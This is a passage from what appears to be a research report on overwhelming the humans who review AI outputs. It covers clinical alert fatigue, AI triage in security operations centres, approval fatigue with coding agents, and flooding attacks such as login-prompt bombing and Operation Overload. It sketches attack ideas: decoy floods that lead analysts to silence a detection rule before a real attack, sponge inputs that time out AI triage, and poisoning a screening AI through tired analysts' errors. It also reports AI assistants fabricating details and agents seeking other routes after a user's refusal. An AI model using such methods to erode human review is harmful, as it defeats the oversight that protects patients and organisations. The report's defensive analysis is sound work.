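The same problem affects studies of attempts to reduce alert fatigue. In one that Ancker and colleagues cite, a hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. This drop may not mean that pharmacists paid more attention. If the hospital had removed half of all alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding every one of those, the rate would have fallen to 86% without any change in behaviour.

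Better evidence comes from a review of patients' charts, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which experts judged whether clinicians had been wrong to override warnings about drug interactions. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This resembles an informational denial-of-service attack, since unimportant alerts seem to have drawn attention away from an important one. Similarly, in a randomised trial of public health messages, each additional message per week reduced by 41% the odds that recipients remembered a message's content.

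Interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) suggest that the timing of alerts matters as well as their number. Staff quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Some felt less fatigue from alerts they considered useless, since they had stopped relying on them. A questionnaire about fatigue could therefore miss a team that no longer relies on its alerts.

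*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews research on devices that track patients' pulse, breathing and similar measures. Of the 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive effects and four found mixed effects. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient's decline, or disabled them because earlier experience with them had been so exhausting.

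### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

AI alerts suddenly surged at American hospitals in spring 2020. Many of these hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, including at most one alert per patient per day.

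| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Between the first two dates, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can explain why a larger share of patients triggered alerts, but not why the total number of alerts rose. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were newly admitted or had become sicker, or from the model misreading the signs of COVID-19. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell these causes apart from their data.

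Even accurate alerts might have had limited use, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections. Each alert still took up staff time. At the University of Michigan, nurses said there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

An attacker might disable the AI without touching its servers, because overloaded staff would turn it off themselves. It is less clear how much a hospital loses when staff do this. In 2021, Wong and colleagues wrote that early warning systems for sepsis had not reliably improved patients' outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of mortality and found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. Admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly. The studies cover many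 kinds of alert system, and hospitals may have improved care in other ways when they introduced one.

Many sepsis alerts are false even in normal conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested a model on 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of these cases and raised six false alerts for every true one. That is about 650 true alerts, 3,800 false ones and 400 missed cases.

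If the model raised alerts for an additional 1% of patients without sepsis, it would produce about 300 extra false alerts, nearly half the number of true ones. COVID-19 changed the patients themselves, but an outsider trying to cause extra alerts would have to tamper with the measurements in patients' records, which is much harder than sending an email to a filter.

### False alarms on brain scans

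Some hospitals use AI to look for brain bleeds on CT scans so that radiologists can read urgent scans sooner. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested one such product on 844 consecutive emergency scans from a Danish hospital. Two senior neuroradiologists determined which scans showed bleeding, and a first-year trainee read the same scans without seeing the AI's results.

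| | AI | First-year trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, out of 63 | 55 | 60 |
| Bleeds missed | 8 | 3 |
| False alarms | 203 | 72 |
| Precision | 21% | 45% |

Nearly four in five of the AI's alerts were false. It raised 203 false alarms, compared with about 45 expected from the accuracy figures in its US regulatory clearance. Most of them came from harmless or already known features, such as a thickened membrane around the brain, calcium deposits and the after-effects of surgery. Calcium deposits become more common with age, and half of the patients were over 67. Scans of ordinary patients therefore triggered the kind of false alarm that researchers have otherwise produced by manipulating images.

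The load was still modest, at just over two false alarms a day over three months. The scans date from 2021, and the hospital used the first version of the software. Antulov and colleagues cite a study of version 3.0 that reported a specificity of 99.5%, meaning it wrongly flagged one in 200 scans without bleeding. At that rate, the Danish scans would have produced about four false alarms. Of the three products compared in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), the one that caught the most bleeds also raised more false alarms.

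Antulov and colleagues did not measure how radiologists responded to the alerts. A survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely gives some idea, although they used a different product (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*). Only 12 considered false alerts rare enough to be acceptable, 22 agreed that the extra time spent on them outweighed the benefits, and 7 said the AI had reduced their reading time.

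Twenty of the 65 radiologists said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions, and some comments mentioned extra consultations with colleagues. Tag and colleagues predicted both effects in their medical scenario. But few radiologists deferred to the AI. Two trusted it when it contradicted their first impression, and four said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI had found nothing.

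These survey answers differ from the behaviour of hurried volunteers, who accepted more of an AI's bad advice. Radiologists who see false alarms every day may have learned to be sceptical. They may also be unaware of how much the AI influences them, and a survey cannot measure influence they don't notice.

Seven respondents complained that the AI's result was sometimes late or missing when they dictated their reports. An attacker who slowed the AI could make this problem much more common. Radiologists would then have to wait, or finish without the AI and perhaps reopen the case when its result arrived.

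### Checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Many American patients can write to their doctors through an online portal. Message volume rose by 157% during the pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Several large health systems now use a language model to draft replies, which a clinician can edit and send or ignore. Unlike the mail filter, the AI decides nothing by itself, and a person remains responsible for every message.

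*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York City for almost a year and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patient messages. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so it gave them more text to look through.

Hu and colleagues found no strong evidence that the drafts save time. In one pilot with 162 health professionals, time spent reading and answering messages did not change, but participants reported less workload and exhaustion. In another, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies. Every study that compared length found that the AI wrote considerably more than people did. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large patient-portal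 study in which errors and unnecessary details in the drafts led to extra editing.

A deliberate flood of long, confusing questions could therefore take up staff time, because someone would have to read a lengthy draft as well as each message. Nobody in these studies tried this, and staff could ignore the drafts if they became a burden.

#### Errors that get past the clinician

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) ran an automated error checker on drafts for 1,570 messages. The checker found 27 errors per 100 drafts among the 132 that clinicians used and 69 per 100 among those they discarded. Clinicians seem to have rejected many drafts with obvious faults, such as an incomplete answer or the wrong patient's name.

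Some less visible errors were more common in the drafts clinicians used than in those they discarded. For example, failures to recognise that the patient needed more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more frequent. With only 132 used drafts, that difference amounts to one or two messages and could easily be chance. Clinicians may also have corrected these errors before replying.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. One note included an invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but when the physicians wrote notes on the same patients by hand, they left out the same information 58% of the time. Without that comparison, the audit would have made the AI look worse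 than the physicians.

The way clinicians correct a draft also affects the result. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some directly, and told the AI what to change in others. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors. Under heavy load, reviewers might well prefer the easier method.

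None of these studies deliberately overloaded the clinicians, so they cannot show how many more errors would get through during an attack. One experiment in Hu and colleagues' review suggests what could happen if clinicians stopped checking drafts altogether. Physicians judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to hypothetical messages from cancer patients risked severe harm or death if sent unedited. The rate for current models could be quite different.

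### Emergency departments next to a cyberattack

Ransomware makes a hospital's data and systems unusable until the hospital pays. These attacks are deliberate, but they mainly reduce the hospital's capacity instead of adding work. They can then overload nearby hospitals, which receive the patients it turns away.

On 1 May 2021, ransomware infected four hospitals in San Diego County with more than 1,300 beds in total. Staff lost access to electronic records and imaging systems, returned to paper, and sent ambulances elsewhere. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two nearby emergency departments whose own systems worked normally throughout. Each column in the table covers four weeks.

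| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment room (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Median total stay of patients admitted to hospital (minutes) | 614 | 822 | 680 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |

The median wait grew by 48% when the number of patients rose by 15%. The wait also grew faster at higher patient numbers, as queueing theory predicts. It rose by two minutes as daily numbers went from 218 to 239, then by another eight minutes as they went from 239 to 251. Part of this increase probably came from a change in the mix of patients, since ambulance arrivals rose by 35% and people who come by ambulance often need more care.

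The share of patients who left before seeing a clinician rose from 2.6% to 5.1%. Their cases were left undecided, and some may have been serious. However, the number of patients who returned within a week of leaving the department or needed readmission within 30 days did not change significantly. Those figures probably exclude people who went to a different hospital.

Season, infections and accidents could have raised patient numbers even without an attack. Demand was still about 10% higher in the four weeks after the attack than before it, so the earlier period may be a misleading baseline. The effects are smaller when the attack is compared with the weeks afterwards, with patient numbers 5% higher, the wait 35% longer, and 38% more people leaving without seeing a clinician.

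Unlike feints, the extra patients in San Diego were real, so staff could not have solved the problem by recognising and discarding them. Clinicians told Dameff and colleagues that the first two weeks were the worst, before hospitals had found ways to cope. A short attack might therefore cause more disruption per day than a long one.

*Health Care Cybersecurity Challenges and Solutions Under the Climate of COVID-19* lists a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic from many computers at once, against the US Department of Health and Human Services in early 2020. The attack disrupted the department's response to the pandemic, but it did not target a clinical AI or the people who review its results.

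### Delay and death

*Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly three quarters of ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 affected patient care, through diverted ambulances, unavailable electronic systems or postponed treatment. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, by medical physicists, describes attacks on a supplier of radiation therapy systems. One American health system could not treat over 200 of its cancer patients for more than a week and had to transfer patients to other hospitals.

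Delays do not affect all patients equally. Confirmed strokes at the two San Diego departments rose from 22 to 47, but the median time from arrival to a brain scan stayed at about 18 minutes. Treatment times did not seem to get longer either, although too few patients received treatment to test this statistically. Hospitals have a special alert that immediately brings a team together for suspected strokes, so most of the delay probably affected other patients.

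This protection depends on knowing which cases are urgent. A DDoD attack undermines that knowledge when the AI sorts the cases, so the stroke results may understate the harm such an attack would do.

There is little evidence on deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that almost 20,000 appointments were cancelled. Dameff and colleagues describe an analysis by Ghafur and colleagues, which found no difference between mortality in the week of the attack and usual mortality, even though admissions and emergency visits had fallen.

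That result is reassuring only for short disruptions, because defenders stopped WannaCry in less than 24 hours and hospitals recovered fairly quickly. Longer delays could still endanger patients with urgent conditions. Dameff and colleagues cite research on major US marathons that linked obstacles to emergency care with outcomes after heart attacks and cardiac arrests. An attack that filled a clinical AI's review queue for an afternoon could harm a few such patients without visibly changing a hospital's death rate.

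## Surveys and operating data from security teams

Many large organisations have a security operations centre where analysts watch for intrusions, a task much like that of the reviewers behind the mail filter. Studies of these centres include interviews, usage records and a trial with planted mistakes. They describe the workload fairly well but provide much less information about the attacks that analysts miss.

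### The path of an alert

Detectors on the network, on employees' computers and in mail systems raise an alert when activity matches a known pattern or looks unusual. A central system collects the alerts and combines related ones. Software, sometimes AI, may then rank them or close those it classifies as harmless. First-line analysts review the remaining alerts and either dismiss each one or escalate it to senior colleagues for further investigation.

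A flood can cause harm at every stage. Sponge inputs could slow an AI that ranks or investigates alerts. Feints mainly fill the first-line queue, because the detectors respond to them as intended. Senior analysts become overloaded if first-line staff escalate doubtful cases to be safe.

### False alarms and harmless triggers

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 staff from seven security operations centres, most of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often reported a security event when there was none, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Yet only six considered current intrusion detection systems inadequate at detecting attacks.

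The 99% in the title comes from one analyst's interview remark about the alarms at their workplace, and is not a measurement. Other analysts distinguished a false alarm, where no security-related event has occurred, from a "benign trigger", where a detector correctly identifies the condition it was built to detect but the cause is harmless. For example, a rule may flag outdated versions of Java that a company knowingly keeps in use.

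One retailer sold a piece of furniture that its system apparently listed as a "drop table". Attackers use a database command with the same name to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The analyst who described the case said they could not turn off the rule that triggered the alarm.

Alerts triggered by harmless activity are useful to an attacker because a more accurate detector would not remove them. The analyst has to find out why the activity happened and may need information from outside the team. At one centre, staff investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that the networking team could not explain either. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

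Five of the seven centres monitored networks for outside customers. Some interviewees said analysts in this position report almost anything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent. A flood aimed at such a provider could therefore also overload its customers' staff.

Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior contacts at the organisations, so the sample may not be typical. The interviews also record what people remember and are willing to say, which may not match how they behave on a busy shift.

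### How analysts cope

In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a review of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) write that overloaded analysts silence whole categories of alerts, skim the queue by severity and rely too much on the severity scores their tools assign. Their only source for these habits is Alahmadi and colleagues, whose main text describes ignored and unreviewed alarms but not the silencing of whole categories. The evidence for sorting by severity is better, since 47% of the survey respondents said they used severity ratings to process alerts.

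The most effective flood would depend on how analysts handle excess alerts. If they open the most severe alerts first, a thousand minor ones will hardly distract them, so an attacker needs decoys that look serious. If they silence any rule that fires too often, the attacker can trigger one rule repeatedly, wait for them to turn it off, and then launch a real attack that the rule would have caught. This method would keep working after the flood ended.

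### Where the alert figures come from

Researchers often write that a typical company receives over 17,000 alerts a week and that more than half are false. In *Cutting the Fuse*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) cite a source for these figures but do not say who collected them, when, or what counted as an alert. Without these details, the figures are not reliable as measurements. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) gives a much higher figure, tens of thousands of alerts a day, also taken from an earlier publication.

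Ndichu and colleagues rely partly on industry reports for alert volumes. A company that sells screening software has an interest in showing that customers receive too many alerts, so its surveys are weak evidence of the typical alert volume.

Estimates of how many alerts are real vary even more. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, one respondent put the share at 1% of investigated alerts and another at 25%. Bono (2025) writes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* that, of 93 randomly selected emails that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 (12%) were malicious.

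These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they describe different stages. A detector's raw output contains far more harmless events than a list of emails that somebody already found suspicious. The stage also determines whether the prevalence effect matters. Sawyer and Hancock found the clearest effect at 1% prevalence. Targets would be far rarer than that for analysts working through raw alerts at 0.01%, but not for those checking reported emails.

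#### When a team is already over capacity

Wu and colleagues estimate from their own experience that ten analysts can process about 300 alerts a day. If the figure of 17,000 alerts a week were correct for such a team, the team would receive about 2,400 a day, eight times its capacity. Under the queue formulas, the backlog would grow without limit at that rate. In practice, teams leave most alerts unopened.

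Additional alerts do damage by making an analyst less likely to open any particular one. If the team chose at random, each alert would have about a 12% chance of being opened on a normal day and a 6% chance if an attacker doubled the number. But analysts do not choose at random, so an attacker might gain more by learning which alerts they skip than by sending thousands of new ones.

The survey by Alahmadi and colleagues suggests that some teams are in this position. Respondents who reported over 100,000 alerts a day worked in large enterprises with fewer than 20 analysts. That is more than 5,000 alerts per analyst, or about one every six seconds of an eight-hour shift, before software combines or removes any. But 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 a day in total.

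### An AI assistant in a university's security team

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) documents in unusual detail how analysts use AI. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's security operations centre during a 14-month study. They found that staff spent much of a shift copying information between tools and only a small part judging whether alerts were real.

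The researchers built an assistant that performs these searches and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst remains responsible for the decision. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six other analysts used the assistant on 108 alerts that they chose themselves. Three of the six handled 100 of those alerts.

| Analyst | Alerts | Median time with the AI | Analyst's own estimate without it |
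|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30–50%, but they compare recorded times with analysts' estimates, from memory, of their earlier times. The recorded times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger. It could also be smaller if the analysts overestimated their earlier times or gave the AI easier alerts. A5's figures show no clear saving, although A5 reported saving ten minutes per alert.

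#### Which verdicts the analysts changed

The analysts reused at least part of the AI's text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67%. They were therefore not simply approving whatever it wrote. The published counts imply the following pattern:

| AI's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
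| Harmless | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

The analysts often corrected the AI when it was too suspicious, but never in the 38 cases where it called an alert harmless. The AI may have been right every time, but if it missed an attack, so did the analyst, and nobody independently re-examined the alerts to check.

Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as harmless came from one rule, which detects web addresses associated with a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students commonly use such services, but the AI did not have this information. This knowledge saved the analysts time, but an intruder who used the same service would trigger an alert that they were used to closing.

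Analysts also deleted the AI's expressions of uncertainty from 26 reports. A senior colleague who read one of these reports would see a firmer conclusion than the AI had reached.

#### What made analysts trust the assistant

In the first four weeks, the analysts used the assistant on three alerts. After the researchers added screenshots of the web pages and tools the assistant had consulted, use rose, reaching 48% of all the centre's alerts in the last four weeks. The screenshots let analysts confirm that a search result was genuine without repeating the search.

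The AI can still misinterpret a genuine screenshot. In one case, it included a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but their count would not include any fabrication that fooled both the analyst and the researchers.

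Greater reliance also makes a slowdown attack more harmful. The system stops any investigation that exceeds its time budget and reports it as failed, so the analyst has to do the work by hand. Near the end of the study, one analyst said they no longer worked on alerts without the assistant. This team could therefore lose most of the time it had gained if inputs made the AI time out.

### A trial with planted mistakes

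Bono's trial measured missed attacks directly. Bono works for Microsoft and tested the company's own AI agent for checking emails that employees report as suspicious. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, who worked on a test platform rather than in live operations.

Each participant judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. One group of 52 received the emails in random order without AI. Another group of 56 saw the AI's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had flagged as malicious listed first. A third group got the same order but did not know about the AI. The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added two errors to each queue by giving one malicious and one harmless email the wrong verdict, with a plausible explanation.

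| Type of email | Judged wrongly without AI | Judged wrongly with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the AI was right | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, and the AI was right | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, but the AI called it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, but the AI called it harmless | 17% | 46% |

The second and fourth differences were statistically significant. When the AI called an email harmless, analysts agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told participants, accurately, that 95% of the AI's "harmless" verdicts were correct.

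#### Where the time was saved

Bono's main result is that analysts with the AI found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono assumed that the AI closes every email it classifies as harmless, as the product does. Participants in the trial reviewed all 25 emails, so he calculated what their rate would have been if they had seen only the ones the AI flagged. He attributes 83% of the gain to this shorter queue and the rest to the AI's verdicts and explanations.

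The times for the full queue fit this account. Analysts with the AI took about 50 minutes and those without it about 57, not a significant difference. (The paper labels these times as seconds per email, but the averages only make sense as minutes for the whole queue.) Almost all the saving therefore came from emails that no person would open.

Bono concludes that people should not review emails the AI considers harmless, because they will usually agree with it anyway. But in the trial, people who saw the AI's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had missed, and closing those emails automatically would have missed them all.

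Suppose the AI catches 80% of malicious emails, close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and analysts confirm 88% of those. The team then catches 70% of all malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts without AI. Bono found no significant difference after adjusting for experience. But if an attacker wrote emails so that the AI caught only 50%, the team would catch 44%.

Automatic closure can protect analysts from a flood of emails that the AI correctly classifies as harmless. But an attacker who gets a malicious email past the AI no longer has to get it past a person. A team has to decide which of these attacks is more likely, and Bono's trial did not test either one.

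#### Other studies of language models in security work

In an earlier trial, Microsoft gave 149 novices an AI assistant. Ndichu and colleagues report that the novices worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate, but caution that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that nobody has independently replicated the result. They also describe a study of 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. In about half of the queries, the analysts asked it to explain or write commands or to work on text. This suggests that they mostly used it to understand evidence and not to make the final decision, but the study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

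Banstola and colleagues cite an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by AI often omitted critical details or contained errors. Summaries that people wrote with AI could reduce effort and were easier to read. An overloaded team would be tempted to use the fully AI-written summaries, which take the least time.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents that write software often ask the user's permission to run a command, open a file or install a program, so the requests in the user's review queue come from the AI itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them.

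In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. Users accepted this risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

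Users can turn on automatic approval and still pay attention to the agent's work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of checking every step.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. It also points out that when a user refuses a request, agents look for another way to proceed. A refusal can therefore lead to more requests, so a careful reviewer may have more work than a careless one.

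According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which build agents, have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause it. These are expert warnings and don't measure how often approval fatigue occurs.

#### Why a high approval rate is hard to interpret

There is little public data on the share of prompts that users accept, and even a precise figure would be as hard to interpret as a hospital's override rate. If two of an agent's 200 daily requests are harmful, a careful user who refuses only those two approves 99%, just one percentage point less than an exhausted user who accepts everything.

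Researchers can tell fatigue from good judgement only if they know which requests were harmful or plant harmful ones themselves, as Bono did with emails. Very fast decisions could be a sign of fatigue, but they could also mean the request was easy to judge.

### Missed attacks that nobody counts

In ordinary work, an analyst who mistakes an attack for harmless activity closes the case, and the records list it as harmless. People usually discover the error only if the attack causes visible damage. Alahmadi and colleagues recount how intruders stole card data from customers of the American retailer Target in 2013. A new detection system had found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Without the theft, ignoring the alarm might have looked correct.

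Researchers could uncover such mistakes by having independent experts re-examine a sample of closed cases, but there is little field research of any kind. Of the 87 core studies of AI screening in Ndichu and colleagues' review, only nine used operational evidence from security teams or their suppliers. The rest relied mainly on public test data or simulations.

Unrecorded mistakes can also affect the AI, because many screening systems learn from analysts' past decisions. Ndichu and colleagues warn that the software may pick up tired analysts' errors. An attacker who exhausted a team for several weeks could, in principle, train the team's AI to dismiss the same kind of attack, so the damage would continue after the analysts had recovered.

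## Reported floods, deliberate and accidental

Organisations sometimes publish accounts of being flooded with more work than their staff could handle. These accounts have no control group, but they show which methods people use outside the laboratory and how a team copes over weeks or months. Five cases are reasonably well documented, and the fullest account comes from a small software project that nobody was trying to attack. The five exclude hospital ransomware because it mainly reduces capacity rather than adding work.

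### Early tools for flooding intrusion detectors

The idea of exhausting analysts by setting off their own detectors is at least 25 years old. In 2001, a program called Stick sent network traffic that imitated many attacks at once to trigger a detector's alarms. *Fun with Packets*, the paper that presents Stick, describes a database filling with alarms from every possible and impossible internet address while the detector's computer is too busy to respond to the command to stop.

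The tool's author then asks which of 60,000 alarms is the real attack, and how many people the organisation has to check them. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take 1,000 hours. *Fun with Packets* compares security teams to emergency services, which estimate their average load and keep only slightly more resources than it requires. A large number of false alarms exceeds that capacity, and the team has to limit itself to critical cases. The queue formulas also show this risk for teams with little spare capacity.

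Stick could also disable the detector. Cortez (2001), in *Re: Stick DOS*, wrote that an error made RealSecure, a commercial detector, turn itself off during testing. Habu (2001), in *Is Stick not dangerous?*, reported that another detector, Snort, crashed after about 20 seconds, although Habu had read that Snort's creator considered the risk very low. A crash stops the flood of alarms to analysts, but it also leaves real attacks undetected.

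Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) published what they called the first academic treatment of this weakness. They outlined how an attacker could use crafted traffic to condition or disable a detector's alarms and then exploit the gap. An analyst who silences a rule because it fires too often leaves the same gap today.

All of this evidence comes from tests. It shows that such floods were easy to produce, but not how often anyone used them against a real organisation.

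### Login prompts at Uber

Many companies ask employees to approve each login on a second device. Someone who has stolen a password can trigger these requests repeatedly until the employee accepts one, a method called login-prompt bombing.

An attacker broke into Uber this way in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought a contractor's password after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. The attacker then repeatedly tried to log in, which sent the contractor approval requests. These blocked access at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

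From there the attacker reached several other employees' accounts and gained wider permissions in tools such as Slack. Uber found that the attacker had downloaded internal messages and accessed or downloaded information from an invoicing tool. It found no evidence that the attacker had accessed the systems that run its apps or the databases that hold users' card numbers and trip history.

Uber does not say how many prompts there were or why the contractor accepted one. ZeroFox, a security company, reports that the alleged attacker also described sending repeated prompts, but an attacker's boasts are weak evidence for the details.

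Fatigue could explain the contractor's mistake, but so could repetition alone. Suppose a person wrongly accepts 2% of prompts and never gets tired. The probability of at least one mistake in 50 prompts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. One wrong answer was enough to let the attacker in, so the attack could work even if the contractor never fell behind or became less careful. The same arithmetic applies when an AI agent keeps rephrasing a request that its user has refused.

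### Email bombing before a fake support call

In email bombing, attackers fill an employee's inbox with unwanted messages. Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist* describes a pattern that Microsoft first reported in May 2024, in which the attacker then calls the employee over Microsoft Teams, poses as technical support, and persuades them to allow remote access to the computer.

These floods are short and intense. CyberScoop's *Ransomware groups pose as fake tech support over Teams* reports up to 3,000 emails in 45 minutes, more than one a second. In a case from ITPro's *Hackers have been posing as IT support on Microsoft Teams*, one user received about 1,000 emails within 50 minutes.

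The emails distract the employee and create a problem that the caller can offer to solve. Someone whose inbox is filling at that speed has good reason to expect a call from the IT department. In Huang and Zhu's model, the attacker hides a real attack among the feints, so an operator who worked fast enough would find it. In these incidents, the real attack arrives by telephone or video call, so reading the emails faster would not help. It is unclear from them how much of the effect comes from overload and how much from the caller's plausible story.

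HotHardware's *3AM Ransomware Gang Hacks Networks With Spoofed IT Calls And Email Bombing* describes an attack in which a caller faked the phone number of the company's IT department and an employee granted the caller access with a remote-help tool that comes with Windows.

Sophos also counted more than 15 incidents in three months, half of them in the last two weeks, according to Dark Reading's *Email Bombing, 'Vishing' Tactics Abound in Microsoft 365 Attacks*. HotHardware reports a later count of over 55 attempts in the first quarter of 2025. Attacks averaged about four a week in both those two weeks and the later quarter, so they may have risen sharply and then levelled off. But Sophos produced both counts, and its staff would naturally recognise more cases once they knew the pattern.

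### Operation Overload

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that sends invented stories to newsrooms and fact-checkers with requests to verify them. According to Recorded Future (2024), the news agency AFP described the campaign in January 2024 under the name Matryoshka. Five months later, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Operation Overload* that the campaign's primary objective was to deplete the resources of fact-checkers, newsrooms and researchers and to exploit their credibility to spread propaganda.

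The messages often look like tips from concerned citizens. They point to fake videos, screenshots or photographs of graffiti, mostly about Ukraine, France and Germany. CheckFirst, the Finnish company where three of the four researchers worked, reported more than 800 targeted organisations.

The campaign sent far fewer messages than its name suggests. Cybersecurity Help's *Pro-Russian actors flooding newsrooms with fake content to overwhelm fact-checkers* reports around 2,400 tweets and more than 200 emails in 2024. That is about three tweets per organisation and one email for every four organisations. Many messages may have gone to several recipients, and researchers can count only the emails they see. But even if each email had reached ten organisations, the average organisation would have received only two or three emails.

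Most of the burden comes from the checking. The same article reports more than 250 published fact-checks that mention the campaign's stories. If each took one working day (an invented figure), the total would be slightly more than a year's work for one person, spread over many newsrooms. Fakes that newsrooms investigated but did not write about would add to this.

The campaign's two aims, exhausting newsrooms and publicising a fake story, can conflict, because a newsroom too exhausted to publish anything gives the story no publicity. Publishing a correction serves both aims, since it takes up the newsroom's time and spreads the story. A fact-checker who recognises the pattern and ignores the message avoids both outcomes, but may then also ignore a similar message from a real reader.

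CheckFirst's third report, *Operation Overload* (June 2025), describes how the campaign escalated and made more use of AI. Since September 2024, researchers had recorded nearly 600 different pieces of false content and over 700 emails, which is still only two or three emails a day across all recipients.

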